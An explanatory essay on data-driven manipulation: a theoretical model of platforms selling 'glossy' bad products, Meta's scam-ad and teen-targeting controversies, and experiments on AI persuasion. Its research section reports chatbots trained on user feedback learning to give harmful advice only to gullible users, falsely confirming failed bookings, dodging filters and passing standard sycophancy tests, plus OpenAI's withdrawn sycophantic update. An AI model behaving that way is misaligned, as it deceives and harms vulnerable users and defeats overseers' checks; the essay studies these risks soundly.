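Better predictions can also help people find things they want. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, a theoretical paper by the economists Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), examines when such predictions harm people instead.

In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time and sets the price. Each product is either good, and worth 1 to the user, or bad, and worth nothing. A user who keeps buying a bad product normally finds out that it is bad after a while. But some bad products are "glossy", with an attraction that hides their faults until it wears off. The paper gives the example of mobile games that draw people in with sophisticated graphics and easy early wins, then make money from in-game purchases.

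The user knows that glossy products exist but can't tell which ones they are. The platform can, because it has data on how similar people behaved. As long as no bad news arrives, the user grows more confident that the product is good:

dμ/dt = μ(1 − μ)(1 − λ)γ.

μ is the user's estimate of the chance that the product is good, λ is the chance that a bad product is still glossy, and γ is how fast bad news arrives once nothing hides it. The platform always charges μ, the most the user will pay.

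Suppose that two products each seem to the user equally likely to be good or bad, and that half of all bad products are glossy. The platform knows that the first product is glossy, and therefore bad. It also knows that the second is not glossy, which raises the chance that it is good to two in three. If the gloss never wears off, the platform will still offer the first product. The user never gets bad news about it, so its price rises from 0.50 towards 0.67 even though it is worthless. The second product has a one-in-three chance of disappointing the user, and the platform would then have to start again with another product at a lower price.

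The result depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, selling bad products isn't profitable, so the platform uses its knowledge to steer people towards better ones, and both sides gain. If it lasts, the platform gains and the user loses. A wider choice of products can then make the user worse off, because the platform has more glossy ones to pick from.

Many investment scams look convincing for months because a fake trading account can keep showing rising profits, while someone who orders a jacket from a fake online shop realizes within weeks that it isn't coming. The model also suggests that a system that learns from clicks is dangerous here, because it counts a click as a success long before the victim discovers the fraud. Meta could correct this by treating clicks on an advertiser's ads as failures once it has removed that advertiser for fraud.

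In the model, the platform sets the product's price and knows which products have misleading appeal, whereas Meta auctions advertising space and may not know that a particular ad is a scam. Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that users never become suspicious of what the platform offers. They note that if users took any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, the platform could not use its extra knowledge at all. They did not test the model on real users.

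### Teenagers' emotional states

Facebook has also been accused of deliberately helping advertisers reach people at vulnerable moments. In May 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked company document about identifying when teenagers felt "worthless", among other things. Facebook denied offering tools to target people by their emotional state and said nobody had used the analysis to target ads.

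Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's director of global public policy until 2017, contradicted that denial under oath before a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). She said Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this information with advertisers as a sign that it was a good time to sell the teenagers something. If a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, for example, an advertiser might want to show her a beauty product. Meta had already dismissed her memoir as a mixture of old claims and "false accusations about our executives".

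Her position and her oath give the testimony weight, but she left the company more than seven years before the hearing, so it is not evidence of what Meta does now. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that a document she had provided showed the advertising division developing tools to target insecure and depressed teenagers. Developing such tools is serious in itself, but it does not prove that advertisers used them. The evidence that they did is still mainly her testimony, which the company disputes.

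Banning labels such as "worthless" would deal with only part of the problem. If a response model has access to the behaviour that goes with feeling worthless, it can learn that people who behave that way buy beauty products, and nobody has to name the feeling or tell an advertiser about it. A rule that protects people in a vulnerable state would have to cover what the model may learn from, as well as what advertisers may request. (European Union law restricts some uses of this kind of data for advertising, especially to children.)

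### Lawsuits over scam ads

Meta's documents suggest that it did not expect legal penalties to outweigh the revenue. In one, Meta anticipated fines of up to $1 billion. According to another, from November 2024, it earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with a "higher legal risk", almost certainly more than any settlement would cost. The same document recorded that the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was about to force them. Stone denied that this was company policy.

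The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing the Reuters articles and accusing it of knowingly exposing users to fraud. Meta disputes the allegations. Private lawsuits have had mixed results at best. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a case over fraudulent property ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that another judge dismissed two proposed class actions over share scams that had cost investors nearly $30 million. The plaintiffs had blamed Meta's AI tools, but the judge held that federal securities law barred their state-law claims.

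Other cases continue, and a central dispute is over Section 230, the US law that generally shields internet companies from liability for what other people post. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America argued in court that the law does not give Meta sweeping immunity, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). The same month, Facebook users asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to let their own case continue. In September Meta asked a court to dismiss another suit, arguing that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (filing quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

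*Meta Crypto Scam Ads Class Action Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) describes the complaint most relevant to prediction, which alleges that Meta helped to create, optimise and target ads for cryptocurrency scams. If a court accepted this, the case would be about what Meta itself did as well as what the fraudsters wrote. As of October 2026, the court had not certified the case as a class action.

### Checking advertisers and using clicks to protect people

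The surest way to protect people likely to click on scam ads is to keep fraudsters out of the ad auction. Taiwan required Meta to verify the identity of all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta complied because the fines would have exceeded its profits there. In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's government reports that investment-scam ads fell by 96% over a year, but it had also introduced other measures, including its own AI system for scanning ads.

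When Meta could not show an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, its system showed some of them more often in other countries, and Meta acknowledged in an internal document that the harm would move with them. Verifying advertisers everywhere would prevent this, but Meta estimated that it would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or nearly $8 billion at the 2024 level. Stone told Reuters that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of revenue now came from verified advertisers. Fraud is most common among the unverified advertisers who provide the rest.

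Ordinary enforcement can reduce scam ads too, if the company keeps it up. In the second half of 2024, a dedicated team cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese ad revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. Meta's internal target was to cut the share across all its advertising from 10.1% in 2024 to 6% by the end of 2026.

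Meta already has the information it needs to protect the people most at risk from scam ads that get through. When it removes an ad as a scam, it can look up who clicked on it. It could then delete those clicks from the data its response model uses, warn those people, and apply a much lower fraud threshold than 95% to the ads they see later. The American postal trial suggests that warnings would help some of them, though probably only a minority. Meta could do all this without collecting more data or giving anyone else access to it. It would have to keep the list of clickers from its advertisers, who could use it as a sucker list.

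## A training experiment in which a language model singled out gullible users

Meta's ad system uses clicks to decide who sees an ad. Chatbot companies collect a similar signal when users give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some of them train their models on it. A chatbot can adapt to people more closely than an ad system because it writes a new message for each person instead of choosing among finished ads. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration that such training can teach a language model to recognise users who reward harmful advice and give it only to them.

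### How the training worked

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. No real people took part. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and in most of the experiments a second copy of Llama played the user. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then retrained the model on those. They repeated the process with each new version until the ratings stopped rising.

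Many training methods need somebody to compare two answers to the same question, but users normally react to the one answer they got. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization can learn from these single reactions, making the model more likely to write replies like those with a thumbs-up and less likely to write replies like those with a thumbs-down. Nobody gave the model manipulative replies to copy. Its replies varied by chance, and retraining made the kinds that pleased the simulated users more likely.

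Williams and colleagues tried this in four settings. In the first, Llama tries to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. Llama learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the second, a user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and the researchers arranged for the risky choice to feel good and raise later ratings. Llama learned to leave out the dangers. In the third, it learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of retraining.

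The fourth setting was a therapy app whose users each struggled with one of twelve problems, including gambling, drinking and theft. Each conversation started with notes the chatbot had supposedly made in earlier sessions, covering the user's job, history, thinking habits and character. At first, every simulated user wanted approval for the harmful habit, and Llama learned to give it. But many real people would think more highly of a therapist who told them an uncomfortable truth, so the researchers split the users into two groups.

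### When only 2% of users are gameable

Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if harmful behaviour can win their approval. The notes on these users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while those on other users implied that they made their own decisions. The two groups also rated replies differently. A gameable user with a spending problem wanted the chatbot to approve of overspending, and a non-gameable one wanted the chatbot to discourage it.

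Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model learned to recognise them from the notes. It encouraged their harmful choices and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell.

One comparison gave a model trained with 10% gameable users two versions of a conversation that differed only in how the notes described the user. In both, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and could hardly stay awake at work asked whether to take some more. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take it. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, it praised his three days off the drug and suggested exercise or meditation.

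Invented ratings show why the training favours this behaviour:

| Chatbot's strategy (illustrative ratings) | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage everyone | 3 | 8 | 7.90 |
| Encourage everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourage only gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the ratings, so a model that couldn't tell the groups apart would learn to behave well. Treating the groups differently gains a model only 0.12 points on average, but the retraining uses individual conversations, and a gameable user's enthusiastic rating can put that conversation among the thumbs-up examples.

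### How clear the signs of gullibility must be

The notes made it almost explicit which users were gullible, but real users seldom reveal this so clearly. Williams and colleagues therefore tried other cues, this time with half of the users gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target gameable users when the notes mentioned gullibility. The researchers suggest that mentioning gullibility may at first make a safety-trained model more careful.

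In another version, the opening text was the same for both groups, so the model could identify gameable users only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. This shows that a model can detect susceptible users without a written label, but with many mistakes.

Mistakes matter more when gameable users are rare. With the invented ratings, encouragement gains 6 points if the user is gameable and loses 6 if not, so it pays only when

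p × 6 > (1 − p) × 6,

where p is the probability that this user is gameable. The threshold is 50%. If the base rate is 2%, a cue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others to lift p that far. A favourite colour that separates the groups perfectly does this easily. The conversations with identical openings don't come close, because the model behaved harmfully less than four times as often with gameable users (75%) as with the others (20%). If it kept to those rates at a 2% base rate, it would lose about 13 times as many points on the other users as it gained on gameable ones. Williams and colleagues expect those rates to change with the share of gameable users, and a model in this position would probably learn to be more cautious.

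The 2% result therefore depends on clear cues. When the signs of vulnerability are faint, being rare gives vulnerable people some protection, but less if the chatbot collects more signs over a long conversation or many sessions.

### Why ordinary tests missed the harm

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on two standard measures of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. Models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original Llama. The model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original.

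The test questions contain no notes about a dependent patient, so nothing in them sets off the harmful behaviour. Testing on a random sample of the therapy users would work better, but a sample of 50 conversations would still have a 36% chance of including no gameable user. With 1,000 conversations, the developer would probably find about 20 harmful ones. A harm rate of 2% might look like ordinary error, even if every gameable user was getting harmful advice.

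Average-case tests can also miss harm when a model treats everybody the same. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three leading models to questions about health and money. An AI judge scored the answers for safety on a seven-point scale, first without a profile of the user and then with one. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The exact scores depend on the judge, which the researchers did not check against a large set of human ratings. But advice to pay off a debt quickly, for example, can be sensible for one person and leave another without rent money, so a judge can't assess its safety without information about the user.

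A developer could look for targeting by sending the same request with different user descriptions, as with the restaurant owner. But it is hard to know which details to vary, and few testers would think of favourite colours. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the model's replies to the kinds of conversation it trained on. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the data.

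### Safety data and filters

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was mixing examples from standard safety datasets into each round of retraining. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it improved the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the harm was decreasing.

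As a second remedy, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations before each retraining and remove those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a long list of ethical principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

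In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the trip. The filter often missed this, even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. Users who are talked out of a trip may never learn about the error, whereas those given a false confirmation find out at the airport.

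*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) re-examined the therapy, advice and political settings and found that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on how researchers design the setting. The effect of safety training in one simulation is therefore a poor guide to its effect in a real product.

Reading the model's reasoning didn't solve the problem either. When Williams and colleagues asked the therapy model to write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In the restaurant owner's case, it also mentioned his dependence and the aim of keeping him in therapy. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, and the researchers had pressed it hard to explain its motives. But writing out the reasoning almost never led the model to change its advice.

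### From simulated users to real ones

The researchers assumed that some people reward harmful advice, and wrote that preference into the simulated users' instructions. They then tested whether training would lead the model to detect the preference and limit the harm to those users. The experiment does not show how many real users behave this way, and the researchers did not try to estimate how often the harm would occur in practice.

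The size of the model is a smaller concern. Training on gameable feedback also produced harmful behaviour in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion. These models are still small by today's standards, and the 2% result comes from Llama alone. A more capable model should be better at spotting faint cues, but it may also start with stronger safety training.

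Feedback from real users does seem to reward some harmful conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to find those that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could distort beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and the risk of distortion was higher when users were vulnerable.

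In a separate set of user-rated conversations, approval was above average for those with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and for those in which users had visibly acted on a false belief that Claude had encouraged. It was well below average when users had sent a message Claude wrote for them and regretted it. Thumbs-up ratings can therefore reveal a mistake that the user notices before rating, but they reward one that the user never recognises. Because users rated whole conversations, they may have liked something other than the distortion.

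Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that stands in for human raters during training, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest had little effect on how often harmful replies appeared. That is better than would be expected from raw approval, but it gives vulnerable users little protection.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

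OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also had a problem with user ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said in its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

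OpenAI's checks before release failed in much the same way as the tests in the experiment. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model.

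OpenAI did not report that the model treated vulnerable users differently. The model agreed excessively with enough users that the company noticed within days. A version that flattered only 2% of users might have stayed in use much longer.

### Training on hearts

Meta has tested this kind of training on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the company's chatbot replies would get a heart reaction. Users gave hearts to about one message in 1,000. The researchers then trained new versions of the chatbot with separate rewards for earning hearts, being helpful and being safe. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version whose training gave hearts the most weight got 28% more of them.

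The trained model's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also dropped. It said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation. One user who typed gibberish got a farewell every time. The model that predicted hearts also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals, since people seldom send a heart after one.

The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where lonely or dependent users are likely to be common. The predictor also took up to ten earlier turns of each conversation as input, so it could in principle learn which users respond warmly to which kinds of reply. Han and colleagues didn't examine whether vulnerable users got different advice. A version trained with less weight on hearts still gained 9.7% more of them and lost only 4% in helpfulness, so a company can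 limit the damage by reducing that weight.

Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. Nobody has established that the training caused this behavior.

### Memory and vulnerable users

In the therapy experiment, the researchers supplied the notes about each user. Many commercial chatbots now write such notes themselves, through memory features that save facts from earlier conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 American students and tested how this history changed five models' advice on personal dilemmas. A memory profile of the user increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1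 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after made-up conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so knowledge of the user does not fully explain the increase.

Two later studies also linked memory to sycophancy. *PersistBench* (2026) found that removing saved memories substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models it tested this way, though they still failed about 30% of the time. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory systems caused more sycophancy than giving the model the old conversations, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts the memories. A short summary may keep a user's opinion but omit the doubts they expressed about it. These studies measured agreement in general, so they don't establish that gullible users get the worst advice.

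Information about vulnerability can also make a chatbot safer. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) tested three models on questions that people with eating disorders might ask. Without information about the user, the models sometimes gave ordinary diet or exercise advice that would be dangerous for these people. Adding a short biography of the user raised the models' safety scores by six to eight points. A chatbot with no information about its users would be unable to exploit their weaknesses, but it would also be more likely to give vulnerable users harmful advice.

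*Beyond Her* (2026) likewise argues that makers of role-play companions should adapt their safeguards to the user. It found that vulnerable users had lower and more volatile emotion scores than healthy users while using the same companion. The vulnerable users may have felt worse to begin with, so it's unclear how much the companion contributed.

### Training for individual preferences

Some researchers want chatbots to learn much more from each user. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on averaged preferences produces a model that suits nobody well. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, the minority gets a model that often frustrates them. She cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models on one benchmark. She accepts that personalisation could lead to psychological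 manipulation, and proposes keeping personalisation within safety limits that apply to everyone.

Williams and colleagues expect targeting to get worse if a separate model is trained for each user. In the invented ratings above, a shared model has to identify which users are gameable and is penalized heavily for mistakes. A model trained only on one gameable person's ratings doesn't have to make that distinction, so the 50% threshold disappears and encouragement always gets the higher rating. Paid raters present less of this risk because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its reply. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't target the most gullible ones.

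Gârbacea's limits make the most sense if they separate style from advice. A developer could let a user's ratings determine how long or technical the replies are, but exclude ratings of replies about drugs, debt or gambling from training. The developer would probably need to check this boundary regularly, because in the filtering experiment the therapy model learned to encourage harmful habits from conversations that the filter had passed as harmless.

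## Experiments on whether personal data makes AI persuasion stronger

In the therapy experiment, the researchers gave the chatbot notes on each user's character. A fraudster without such notes could try to infer the same information from what a person writes, then use it to persuade them. People who worry about this often merge three claims: that a language model can infer traits from text, that a message fitted to those traits is more persuasive, and that the traits indicate who can be persuaded at all. Experiments strongly support the first claim and suggest that tailoring helps a little on average. The third claim is the only one about susceptibility, and it has the weakest evidence.

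### Inferring traits from text

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how well general-purpose language models could estimate people's traits from their social media posts, as researchers were already doing. They showed nine models comments by Reddit users and asked for three guesses at each personal attribute, such as age, sex or location. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time. Human labellers had supplied the answers, so the test covered attributes a careful reader could work out. GPT-4's main advantages over such a reader are speed and low cost. All the models did worse on the attributes the labellers found hard.

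Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that tries to draw personal details out of its user. Its first guess was right 60.3% of the time for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex. Always guessing the more common sex would be right at least half the time, so 67.9% is a modest improvement. The 60.3% for location is far better than chance because there are so many possible locations.

Some later tests also give credit if the right answer is among a model's top three guesses. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model that places a user from Qatar in Kuwait, Qatar or Bahrain, in that order, and so fails on its first guess but passes on its top three. First-guess accuracy is the relevant measure for tailoring, since a message can usually fit only one guess.

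Messages that an AI assistant sends for a user can also reveal private facts about that user. *InferPriv* (2026) tests whether a model can infer such a fact from the message alone. The model must name the private fact behind a request, such as an illness or a religion, and gets no credit for repeating the request itself, such as the need for a particular meal. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that such leaks can add up over repeated conversations.

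Personality is less clear-cut than age or location, because predictions of it are checked against questionnaire scores. Researchers have still estimated it from Facebook likes, social media posts, profile pictures, card spending and phone sensors, according to *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024).

Wrong guesses reduce the value of tailoring. Suppose a message has two versions, and sending the right one gains *d* points of persuasion while sending the wrong one loses *d*. If the sender guesses the trait correctly with probability *a*, the average gain is

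a · d − (1 − a) · d = (2a − 1) · d.

The sender keeps only about a third of the possible benefit when sex is predicted with the simulated chatbot's 67.9% accuracy, and about 70% when accuracy is 85.5%.

### Ads matched to personality

Matz and colleagues had OpenAI's models write ads for particular kinds of people, and tested them in seven small experiments with 1,788 participants in total. In the first, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone ads, such as one written for extraverts and one for introverts. The more extraverted people were, the more they preferred the ad for extraverts. Matching also worked for openness to experience and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. A repeat with 471 people found the same pattern with smaller effects. Telling people that an AI had tailored the ads to personality made no significant difference, so matching doesn't seem to depend on secrecy.

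The results were weaker when the researchers asked about money. In one experiment, 192 people saw several iPhone ads and said how much they would pay for the phone. After adjusting for responses to the other ads, the researchers found that people whose extraversion was one standard deviation higher said they would pay about $33 more after seeing the ad aimed at extraverts. In a stricter version, 320 people each saw only one iPhone ad. They still rated an ad that matched their personality as more effective, but matching had no significant effect on how much they said they would pay.

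Six of the seven experiments compared a matched ad with one written for somebody else. A matched ad could do better in that comparison just because the other ad puts people off, as an ad about parties might put off an introvert. A seller deciding whether to buy personal data would want to know whether a matched ad beats a good general one, which these six experiments didn't test.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* scored ten real Facebook ads on how much they would appeal to people who are open to new experiences. In samples of 440 and 804 people, participants found an ad more persuasive when its score was close to their own openness. The study has a similar limitation, because finding an ad persuasive is different from being persuaded by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's style affected how much people trusted it, without consistently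 changing what they gave to charity.

### What the 81% figure compares

The most widely quoted result comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They randomly assigned 900 people to short online debates against either another person or GPT-4, on topics such as school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

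| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent, relative to a human without data |
|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% (not significant) |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% (not significant) |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% |

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Comparing the two GPT-4 groups isolates the effect of the data. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, an increase of roughly 49%.

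The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected the P value to 0.07 in *Author Correction*, citing a calculation error. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so using personal data might have had no effect or might have more than doubled the odds. Each GPT-4 group had only 150 people, which was too few to tell.

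*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published a month after the correction, repeats the mistaken reading. It gives 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data and calls the role of personalisation "decisive".

### Larger experiments

Two other research teams compared tailored messages with general ones and found no clear benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, put data about each participant into GPT-4's instructions. These messages were persuasive, but no more so than messages written without the data. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found much the same in two studies of controversial American issues.

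The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement out of 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

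The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. In the first, they told the model the person's starting opinion and the reasons they gave for it. In the second, they trained the model on past conversations labelled with this information and nine further facts, such as age and party. In the third, a separate model used the same information to pick the draft reply it predicted would be most persuasive from several options, which makes it a kind of response model for replies.

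Without personal data, the conversations moved opinions by 8.5 points, according to the published version. Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5% of that effect, and no personalisation method added more than one point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence moved opinions 2.29 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so the gain from personalisation was similar to the gain associated with one or two more claims.

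These results conflict less than they seem to. The small gain in the 2025 experiments is well within the range consistent with Salvi and colleagues' data. Matz and colleagues mostly measured how people rated ads, and compared matched ads with mismatched ones. The larger experiments measured opinion change and compared tailored messages with strong general ones, which leaves less room for improvement. A chatbot also learns about people as they argue with it, so the "non-personalised" conversations may have included some tailoring.

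The effect of personalization may also depend on the kind of data and the topic. Knowing someone's age and party may reveal little about which argument would convince them. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts stress that they tested one model with one style of instruction and expect other experiments to find benefits. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* links the success of personality-tailored messages to their topic.

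A 5% improvement could still be worthwhile for a fraudster. In the invented example, 2,000 of the 50,000 people on the model's list would pay $100 each. If tailoring raised the number who paid by 5%, it would bring in another $10,000. Tailoring every message would cost $2,000 at four cents per email, which is what Heiding and colleagues' phishing tool cost. But selection was worth far more than tailoring, since choosing those 50,000 people with a model instead of at random raised the profit by $175,000.

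Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, made the best-known claim about tailoring when it advertised that it could sway voters with messages matched to their personalities. It obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to this. That was a serious breach of privacy regardless of whether the messages had any effect. The company never published a controlled trial showing that its messages worked. In April 2018, weeks after the scandal broke, Madsen and Pilditch wrote in *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* that it "remains open" how effective such campaigns are. The later experiments make a large effect unlikely, though none of them tested the company's own ads.

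### Persuasion without a profile

Language models have become very persuasive without personal data. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further.

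The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

Adapting to the listener did not obviously help the human persuaders. They said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but these were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. This is weak evidence, because the persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to stories when facts were not working.

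Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people who heard more inaccurate claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up. A fraudster can exploit this without knowing anything about the listener.

Getting people to have the conversation is harder. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

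Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert chatbot argued against each person's own view, so it used some personal data, but it could do this only when the subject came up. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political danger, since a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise argues that the strong results in studies have not appeared in the real world.

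This obstacle protects people from political persuasion more than from fraud. A fraudster raises the subject in the first message, and anyone who replies to a job offer or a prize notice has agreed to talk about it. Fraud also differs from both the covert chatbot and the open one, because the fraudster hides the lie but makes the request openly.

### Who changes their mind

Some people change their views much more than others in these experiments, and the clearest predictor is what they already think. In the 2025 experiments, the average shift was 9.4 points, but it was 15.2 among people who had initially disagreed. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points.

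Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of the listener, including demographic, political and psychological ones, affected the AI models' lead over human persuaders. After correction for the number of tests, only initial agreement and knowledge of the issue did. The lead was 8.7 points for people with relatively low initial agreement and 3.7 for those with relatively high agreement. It was 7.0 points for people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 for those who knew more. Because these figures measure the gap between AI and human persuaders, they would not identify a group that both persuade easily.

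Other studies find that AI persuasion affects people differently. *Sensed but Not Told* cites an experiment on deceptive AI arguments in which the effect depended on people's earlier opinions, their knowledge of the topic and how much the topic mattered to them. *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Век, reports on a trial in which an AI phoned about 4,300 Americans to argue about politics. The result depended on the topic and the person who answered, while a male and a female voice worked about equally well.

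People's prior opinions and knowledge vary by subject, so they are not signs of general gullibility. A person who knows nothing about pension rules may know a lot about immigration. If fraud works the same way, the most useful things to know about someone are whether they have heard of the particular scam and whether they want what it offers. That would fit the earlier evidence that different frauds have different victims, and would help explain why a single fraud-risk score predicts poorly.

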